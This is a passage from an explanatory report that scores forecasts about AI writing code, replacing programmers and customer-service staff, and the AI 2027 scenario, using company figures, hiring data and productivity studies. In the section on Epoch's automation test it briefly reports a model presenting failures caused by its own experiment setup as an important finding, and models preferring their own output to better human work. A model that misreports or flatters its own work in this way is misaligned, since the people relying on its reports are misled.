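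Greenblatt also estimated how confident Amodei had been. If "three to six months" implied a median of four and a half, Amodei was giving about a 65% chance of success within six. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and guessed that he had earned a little over one bit of credit relative to Amodei, meaning he had given slightly more than twice as much probability to what actually happened. Amodei's implied chance of failure was 35%, so Greenblatt's must have been somewhat above 70%. But Amodei never stated the 65%, so it doesn't count against his calibration. He did give a probability of "70 or 80 percent" that day that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and be able to do any remote job within two to four years. That forecast isn't due until March 2029.

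### Anthropic's code in 2026

On 29 January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a much stronger claim. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said he had not written or edited a line of code by hand for over two months. He said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He put the share of AI-written code across the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%".

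In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90%. Cherny's number is good evidence about his own team but weak evidence about the whole company, because he runs the team that builds the tool and probably saw its heaviest users every day. He may also have been counting differently.

A few months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code.

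People didn't type all of the other 20%. Claude wrote some of those lines but Anthropic's tracking missed them, and ordinary software generated others. If these two groups make up a little over half of the 20%, Claude wrote at least 90% of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote.

Another figure from Anthropic makes this likely. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when people still wrote nearly all of it. An engineer who still typed as much code as in 2024 would account for 12.5% of the new total. The human share can exceed 10% only if engineers type more than 80% as much as they did then, and by their own accounts they type far less. One employee said in about May that they had not written any code for about five months. So Anthropic had very probably passed 90% by the end of June 2026, even if Cherny's January claim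 was premature.

### Google and the rest of the industry

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had saved the forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. But in *Claim Chowder*, posted there on 13 March 2026, he wrote that AI may well generate 90% of all new lines of code, or even more. He thought Amodei's mistake was to talk as if AI would write the code that people used to write, when much of the AI-written code was for apps and services that nobody would have built before.

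Suppose programmers used to write 100 lines of code a day. AI could take over 90 of those lines, or it could add 900 more while programmers keep writing their 100. AI's share is 90% in both cases, but programmers lose most of their old task only in the first.

Gruber had no data, and nobody has measured the worldwide share. The best series from a large company is Google's. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the AI-written share of Google's new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the results. The ratio of AI-written to other new code therefore rose from 1:3 to 1:1 in about a year, then to 3:1 in about six months, tripling each time. Another tripling would make it 9:1, or 90% AI-written, and at the latest pace that would have come around October 2026. This extrapolates from three rounded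 numbers, and Google may have slowed down.

One part of Google did pass 90%. By September 2026, AI had made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. But agents handled only 11.9% of changes with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, a person had to set the direction, correct the agent repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

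The numbers are lower outside the AI companies. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. The US figure is at the top of Krishna's range. In a 2025 survey by the code-checking company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code on average, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% for 2026, from a survey by JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. In that survey, 90% of developers used coding agents every week.

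These surveys may understate AI's share of all lines because they give each developer equal weight, while heavy users of AI produce far more code. If one developer never uses AI and another's code is 84% AI-generated, their average is 42%, the same as Sonar's. But if the second merges eight times as much code, like an Anthropic engineer in 2026, AI wrote 75% of their combined lines. Gruber could be closer to the truth than the surveys suggest, though this example is extreme and the survey respondents were guessing.

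### Why more code has meant only a little more software

A high share of AI-written code would matter most if it made programmers much more productive, but it might not. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings, testing and reading other people's changes. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and using it takes no time, the engineer saves 27% of the week and can do about 1.4 times as much work. If the engineer has to spend all the saved time checking the AI's code, there is no gain.

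AI can even slow developers down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small, and developers who know a project well have the least to gain from help. But the trial is a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, including those of people at AI companies.

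In METR's follow-up with newer tools, published in February 2026, developers from the original trial were instead about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones were about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some didn't sign up, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. Both choices would make AI look less useful than it was.

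*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, found a much larger effect among 802 developers at a single company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, but developers may have inflated the count to meet the target, for instance by splitting one change into two.

The researchers looked for signs of this and found little. Output rose by only about 9% around the date of the order. The larger growth began when each developer started using AI, and output doubled after about nine months of use. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of pull requests. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and did 11% of their work outside office hours, up from 7%. The extra days explain only a small part of the increase, since twice the output over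 8% more days is still about 1.9 times as much per day.

The value of the changes is harder to judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* was written without access to the firm's records of reported faults, so it cannot rule out that some of the additional repairs fixed defects AI had introduced. In the study, however, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature.

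In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect from the first draft of code to the finished product. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of when each one used AI, and compared developers who had adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, by 30%. In four app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in overall app use.

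The gap between lines of code and releases was even wider for the newest tools. Developers using them produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, or about seven times as many lines per release, according to Quartz (2026).

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists often describe such a case with a formula like this, where A is the AI's effort, H is the human's, and both start at 1:

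output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, while the equal weights are only for illustration. If H stays at 1, output rises by 24% when A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and by only 26% if A becomes infinite. Beyond a certain point, more code adds almost nothing because every release still needs a person to decide what to build and whether it works.

Code review is one bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The firms' output rose by less than their coding did. Anthropic reports the same bottleneck among its own engineers and says its eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly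 overstates the true productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much as they could without it, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high. In October 2025, Greenblatt had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of AI writing a high share of code with a modest effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came a few weeks after the period in which AI made 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, and its first finding on AI research was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". According to Huxiu, DeepMind's chief was more bullish in late November and credited the strong results of the Gemini 4 models partly to AI's help in designing and testing them. Both can be true if that help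 improved the models without making the whole process much faster.

### Scoring the forecast

The six-month deadline was 10 September 2025, 184 days after the statement. If Cherny's "pretty much 100%" is right, Anthropic passed 90% no later than 29 January 2026, day 325, and the delay ratio is at most 325/184, or about 1.8. Based on the company's own measurements, the safer date is the end of June, day 477, which makes the ratio at most 2.6. Greenblatt was about right in expecting nine to fifteen months in total, a ratio between 1.5 and 2.5.

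| Claim, March 2025 | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code at Anthropic | 6 months | False | Yes, very probably | At most 1.8 (Cherny) or 2.6 (measured lines) |
| AI writes 90% of the code everywhere | 6 months | False | Not shown; surveys suggest about half | Above 3.4 if not |
| AI does 90% of programmers' work | 6 months | False | No | Above 3.4 |
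| AI writes essentially all code at Anthropic | 12 months | Disputed, and hedged | Disputed | At most 0.9 if Cherny is right |
| AI writes essentially all code everywhere | 12 months | False, but hedged | No | Above 1.7 |

The twelve-month claims count neither for nor against Amodei, because he said "may". By Cherny's account, the claim about Anthropic came true almost six weeks early, but the spokesperson's figure from the same day, 70 to 90%, is less than "essentially all".

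Gruber wrote almost exactly a year after the forecast, so if he is right about the world's code, the ratio for the second row is about 2. He would be right only if we count every line anyone generates, including weekend projects nobody else will ever run. Amodei's deadline was much too early on every reading, but his 90% was a better guide to the leading AI companies in 2026 than Krishna's 20 to 30%. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, by 2030.

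In January 2026 Amodei moved on to engineers' whole job, which he said AI might be able to do within six to twelve months.

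## Claims that agents would replace staff: programmers and customer service

Other executives had been forecasting the end of programming as a profession for about two and a half years before Amodei's prediction of January 2026. In 2023 Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, told a London conference, "There's no programmers in five years," according to Goldman Sachs, which hosted it. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* reports that he said the same in an interview, and Hot Air's *Learn to code?* (2023) dates the news to the first week of July. Mostaque also said that AI had written 41% of new code on GitHub, which was almost certainly too high, since the study published in *Science* in January 2026 found only about 29% for US programmers' Python functions.

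Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a smaller claim with a much shorter deadline. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, he said that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could do the job of a "mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). On an earnings call later that month, he spoke of an agent with the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). That is narrower than doing an engineer's job, which also includes working out what to build and getting colleagues to agree. In April he predicted that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe half" of the development on one project (Michigan Public, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025).

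Marc Benioff announced on a podcast in December 2024 that his own company, Salesforce, would hire no more software engineers in 2025, and he credited AI with making engineers 30% more productive (Martin, 2024, *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*). In another interview, he said only that Salesforce was "seriously debating" a freeze, according to ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*. But he told investors, "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year," as quoted in TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*.

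Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the strongest claim. On 10 April 2025 he told a summit in Washington that AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, and that the whole industry believed this (SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*). He also expected AI to surpass the best human mathematicians within the year, according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*.

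Amodei's forecast is the latest in this series, and its deadline is near. He told The Economist on 20 January 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could handle "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*.

### Ability, hiring and job losses

AI may be able to do the tasks in a job before any company changes its hiring, and a company can stop hiring without anyone losing a job. Zuckerberg and Amodei were talking about what AI could do, Benioff about hiring, and Mostaque and Schmidt about whether the jobs would exist. The press often treated these claims as the same. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) stated that Amodei "believes software engineers may soon be an extinct species", but the remark it quoted was about what models could do.

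If a company has 1,000 engineers, 8% of them leave each year, and it stops hiring, it will have about 780 after three years without laying anyone off. The people who would have filled the other 220 jobs, many of them recent graduates, don't appear in any count of layoffs, so a low number of layoffs is poor evidence that AI has had no effect.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has tried to test directly whether AI can do its employees' work, which is mostly research rather than software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that October. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment design. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and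 no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded the models' results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but Hong found that no model reached the employee standard on any task.

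A manager needs work that meets every requirement, and a model that meets 82% of them on average may rarely produce it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the rest. It then meets all ten only 14% of the time. To do so half the time, it would need a probability of 0.93 for each. The average can therefore rise a long way before a manager can hand over a task, and a small further improvement can then make it possible to hand over many.

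The mistakes were not all small. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts but designed a chart that was too cluttered to read easily. In November, models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

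The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch had partly automated that step but was still advertising jobs in research, design, product and media.

Models did better at Epoch's coding tasks than at those requiring judgment. In September 2026, testers at the newsletter Latent Space, who had used over 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, described GPT-6 Astra as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". They had early access and were enthusiastic, but the claim is plausible for clearly specified work. It is less plausible for the whole job, given how often people at Google DeepMind still had to steer or correct the AI that autumn.

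### Hiring at Salesforce and elsewhere

Salesforce did stop expanding its engineering staff. *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Benioff said in May 2026 that the company had employed about 15,000 engineers for around two years. But a constant headcount doesn't mean Salesforce hired no engineers. If 8% left in a year, it would need 1,200 replacements to stay at 15,000. Some may have moved from other departments, since 51% of all the company's hiring in the first quarter of 2025 was internal (Ma, 2025, *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce*). It would still be surprising if none came from outside, and Benioff later called the headcount only "mostly flat" in an interview quoted by ITPro.

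It is also unclear how many jobs AI prevented. A 30% rise in productivity is equivalent to 4,500 extra engineers, but Salesforce might never have wanted that many. Its revenue was growing by 9% a year, and if its engineering staff had grown at the same rate, it would have added about 1,350 people a year. Benioff could also make his prediction come true by refusing to hire, so its success is weaker evidence of his foresight than a correct forecast about other companies would be.

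Schmidt predicted that AI would replace most programmers by April 2026. That month, employers advertised 14% more software development jobs on Indeed than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). More than 47% of those advertisements mentioned AI. Employers would have been unlikely to look for more developers if AI had just replaced most of the ones they had.

Indeed's research department, Indeed Hiring Lab, found that US software postings rose by almost 15% from the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 to mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level in mid-2026, which implies that they were about 37% below it when Claude Code came out. Most of the recovery came in 2026, since Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) shows almost no change in software postings in the year to 23 January.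 Developers' wages had risen by 2.1% over the year, the same as other workers'.

*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) gives a gloomier picture of technology companies. Their engineering openings worldwide grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer openings than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the twelve months to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak.

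Since January 2024, engineering openings in Rachitsky's data have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky attributes this to good engineers becoming harder to find. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Either way, a rise in postings is weaker evidence of a recovery than a rise in hiring would be.

Official figures don't show a collapse in programming jobs either, although the detailed ones are old. The US gained 41,060 computer jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, according to *More H-1Bs than There Are Computer Jobs* (Miano, 2026). Miano was arguing against visas for foreign workers, but the number comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) still listed a projected gain of 267,700 software developer jobs, or 15.8%, between 2024 and 2034. Its next projections, from August, show a gain of 17,470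 a year for 2025 to 2035, as listed by Wagedex. That is about a third less growth over a decade.

### Young developers

The strongest sign that AI has taken jobs from programmers is a fall in employment among those at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest US payroll company to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. Employment of young customer service workers had also fallen.

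Companies cut back for many reasons, so the economists compared workers of different ages and occupations within the same company at the same time. A drop in sales or a rise in interest rates that affects a whole company equally can't explain why its young programmers fare worse than its young staff in jobs less exposed to AI. But the comparison doesn't rule out causes specific to programmers. For example, a company that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic may have stopped hiring them. The decline also began when AI could do little more than complete a few lines of code, which seems too early for AI to be the main cause.

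In a second study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger followed 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Junior employment fell at adopters compared with other companies, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than because more juniors left. Companies that advertise such jobs may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study can't prove that AI was the cause.

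Beginners have mostly not benefited from the recovery in postings. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports both a similar 20% fall in young developers' employment and the 15% rise in listings. A graduate looking for a first job could reasonably feel that Mostaque was right, even though the profession as a whole was growing.

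### Klarna's 700 agents

The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known claim about replacing customer service staff. On 27 February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, asked about the same problem again 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of eleven.

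Klarna's figure of 700 agents was an estimate of work, not a count of people who had lost their jobs. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained on the day of the announcement that outside firms employed the roughly 3,000 agents who handled its customer service and could move them to other clients. Divided among 700 agents, 2.3 million conversations come to more than 150 each per working day, so many of them must have been short and simple. Two thirds of the chats amounted to less than a quarter of the human agents' work.

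Klarna's own staff was shrinking too, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. The company had mostly stopped hiring and let people leave. But it also had reasons to save money that were unrelated to AI. It had dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, when investors had turned against unprofitable technology companies.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person, and Klarna began a small trial of recruiting people to work from home at hours they chose. Klarna kept the assistant, though many commentators took his remarks and the hiring as an admission that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, 22% more than in the original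 announcement, and had saved $60 million.

Klarna had been too confident about quality, but it still has AI answer most routine questions and now offers people for the rest. Its original claim about the volume of work has held up, at least by Klarna's own count. The claim that customers were just as well served is much more doubtful, because satisfaction scores come only from customers who respond, and Siemiatkowski later conceded that quality had suffered.

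### Salesforce's support staff

In July 2025, Benioff argued that agents made people more productive but were too unreliable to automate whole jobs (Kahn, 2025, *Why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*). By then, Salesforce's own agents were resolving 85% of customer service inquiries. About a month later, Benioff said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads".

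The two figures are consistent only if the agents took the easy inquiries. If the number of inquiries stayed the same, people handled 15% of them with 56% of the former staff, so each remaining inquiry took almost four times as much staff time as the average one had before. Some of the 85% may also be questions that customers would once have answered themselves on a help page. For both reasons, a company that automates 85% of its inquiries should not expect to cut its support jobs by the same share.

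Fewer than 4,000 people lost their jobs when Salesforce removed 4,000 support positions. The company said it had moved hundreds of support staff into sales and other departments, and that it no longer needed to replace those who left. It has not published a full account of where everyone went.

In December 2025, a Salesforce product executive told The Information that the company had been more confident in language models a year earlier. Salesforce was adding fixed rules to make its agents more predictable, but it was not returning to its old staffing. In May 2026, Benioff told investors that agents could "provide service" but still weren't doing the job of his salespeople, according to Burleigh. Sales was almost the only department still growing.

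National figures show a similar trend but not its cause. Employment of customer service representatives in the US fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald. For 18 occupations that the government considers highly exposed to AI, JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports a fall of 0.2%, or 1.6% without medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the health care industry. But companies have been moving call centers abroad for decades, which also lowers US employment. US figures also exclude workers abroad, so they would not show AI replacing a customer service worker in the Philippines who works for a Swedish company.

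### Cuts by AI and cuts explained by AI

Executives have good reasons to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Telling investors that AI has made the company more efficient sounds much better than admitting that it hired too many people in 2021, and at Salesforce the claim also advertises the product. Amazon's layoffs show that a company's stated reason may be weak evidence. When Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs in October 2025, its message to staff described AI as transformative, and many reports blamed AI for the cuts. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were about culture and not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Engineers made up almost 40% of 4,700 cuts in three states, according to Burleigh, but that doesn't show whether AI took over their work.

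Replacement is more convincing if:

- the amount of work stays the same or grows while the staff shrinks;
- records show that AI is doing the work, and the cuts fall mainly on the people who used to do it;
- similar companies without the AI don't make the same cuts;
- the company doesn't later hire other people or contractors for the same work.

Customer support at Salesforce and Klarna meets the first two conditions fairly well, by the companies' own accounts. Neither case has a comparison with similar companies, and Klarna partly fails the last condition because it recruited people again. Outsiders can't check most of the numbers.

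The case is much weaker for programmers as a whole. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, points out that software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* links the fall to higher interest rates and to technology companies hiring more frantically in 2022 than any other industry. According to CIO Dive, Indeed economist Laura Ullrich also partly blames overstaffing, though she thinks AI has played a role more recently. Demand for programmers fell furthest before coding agents were any good and rose after they improved, which is the opposite of what should have happened if agents were replacing programmers on a large scale.

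Agents may have held back a recovery that would otherwise have been stronger. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026, but on average recovered the most in the last of those years. Lower interest rates or a rush to build AI products could hide a good deal of replacement. But the general labor market shows no sign yet of a wave of job losses. The US added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and unemployment was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

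### Scoring the claims about staff

Zuckerberg's forecast fails at the end of 2025 on either reading. Cognition then still described Devin as junior at carrying out work, and the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The narrow reading covers only coding and problem-solving on clearly specified work. On that reading, a reasonable date for success is the release of GPT-6 Astra, twenty months after the claim.

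| Claim | Time allowed | Deadline verdict | Has it happened by 6 December 2026? | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, July 2023: no programmers | 60 months | Not due until July 2028 | No | Above 0.68 |
| Klarna, February 2024: AI does the work of 700 agents | None (present tense) | True, by Klarna's count | Yes | None |
| Klarna: AI serves customers as well as people do | None (present tense) | Doubtful | Not shown | Over 33 months if not |
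| Benioff, December 2024: no growth in engineering staff in 2025 | 12 months | True | Yes | 1 |
| Benioff: no engineers hired at all in 2025 | 12 months | Not shown, and unlikely | Not shown | None |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI codes like a mid-level engineer | 12 months | False | Yes, on clearly specified work | About 1.7 |
| Zuckerberg: AI does a mid-level engineer's whole job | 12 months | False | No | Above 1.9 |
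| Schmidt, April 2025: AI replaces most programmers | 12 months | False | No | Above 1.6 |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI can do most of engineers' work | 12 months | Not due until 20 January 2027 | Disputed | Above 0.87 if not |

Schmidt did much better on mathematics. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to Latent Space. If that counts as surpassing the best people, this half of his forecast came true at most about five months late.

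People will disagree in January about whether Amodei's "most, maybe all" came true. AI already writes most of the code at several leading companies, so he is right if engineers' work means code, but wrong if it also includes the choices and corrections that people still make. In a related forecast in February 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). Because he said "could", the forecast can't formally be scored as a miss, but employers are still advertising for software engineers.

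Mostaque's prediction runs until July 2028, about nineteen months from now. The US had roughly 1.7 million software developers in 2024, and almost all of those jobs would have to disappear by then for the prediction to come true in the US alone.

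## AI 2027 and other forecasts that extended a measured trend (2025)

Schmidt and Zuckerberg gave dates by which AI would replace or match programmers, but no calculation behind them. Other bullish forecasters in 2025 projected the growth of something already measured, such as a test score or the length of tasks that agents could complete. Anyone can check these forecasts long before their final deadlines by comparing new measurements with the projections.

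The best known of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds agents to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By the end of that year it has superintelligence. Those events made the scenario famous, but none is due yet. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 are less dramatic, and most can be scored.

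### Agents in 2025, as the scenario described them

In the scenario's mid-2025, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses, but the agents "struggle to get widespread usage". Coding and research agents get less publicity but begin to change their users' professions. Agents look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable in practice. The best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, and many companies find uses for them anyway.

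Nearly all of this happened. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but the product lost most of its users within months. By September, Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. AI 2027 said superintelligence might be less than three years away, yet it described the agents of 2025 more soberly than Kevin Weil did. He had "no question" that ChatGPT would soon be getting restaurant reservations.

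Some of these predictions were easy. OpenAI's Operator had been on sale since January and was already struggling, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues only had to predict that its successors would struggle too. They were wrong to put OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since the leading American companies were at most two months apart. They also described OpenBrain's agent as great at helping with AI research, but real models in 2025 helped much more with coding than with the rest of the research.

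### Dividing actual progress by predicted progress

The authors scored their own numerical predictions in early 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated a pace for each one, where 1 means that AI progressed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For a simple score, the calculation is

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

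AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% at the time of the forecast to 85% by mid-2025. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test.

AI 2027 was more accurate about money. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. But OpenAI didn't reach a $500 billion valuation until October 2025, while a company in the scenario reached it in June.

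The AI Futures Project put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories of prediction such as revenue and computing power. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions would have been 75%, and their median 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The project thought computing power should not count for almost half of the result, so it used the lower number.

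At 65% of the predicted pace, progress takes about 1.5 times as long, so an event that the scenario places twelve months after publication should happen after about eighteen. If the pace stayed the same, the scenario's year of rapid progress, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

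The pace for time horizons depends on which curve is used, because the graph that readers saw in April 2025 had an error. METR's measurements at 80% success rose at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same forecasting model. Comparison with the corrected curve is a fair test of the model, but the published curve is a fairer test of the public forecast because it is the one readers saw.

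The most important result for the rest of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, which the authors call uplift, because OpenBrain's rapid progress in 2027 comes from AI doing that research. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, the authors judged that they had overestimated the starting point, and that uplift at the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario.

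### The second grading, from August 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, or a delay ratio between 1.1 and 1.4. It had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025.

These removals probably pulled the average in opposite directions, since the SWE-bench prediction was one of the worst and most of those about computing power were good. But removing a bad category makes a big difference when an average has only a few. For example, if five categories have paces of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is 0.66, and removing the lowest raises it to 0.78 even though AI has not progressed any faster. So the rise from 65% to 70–90% is weak evidence that AI caught up with the scenario.

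The better score for what *AI 2027* said about 2025 is 65%, because a list for judging forecasters should include their misses. Ignoring a missed deadline from 2025 is reasonable when estimating how fast AI is progressing in August 2026, which is what the authors wanted to know.

The AI 2027 team judged their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to have been very accurate. They called the next one "more of a miss". It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power, and there is no sign of that. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they felt that people were talking about AI far more than a year before. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, but still counted the forecast as a miss.

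### A median that moved later, then earlier

*AI 2027* used earlier dates than its authors considered most likely overall. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, their rough median for a superhuman coder in April 2025 was 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030. People who described the scenario as a prediction of superintelligence by 2027 overstated how bullish its authors were.

Since then, the authors have mostly forecast a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians in the table come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), except the one in the first row, which is for the superhuman coder.

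| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 2028 (the group's rough median) | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

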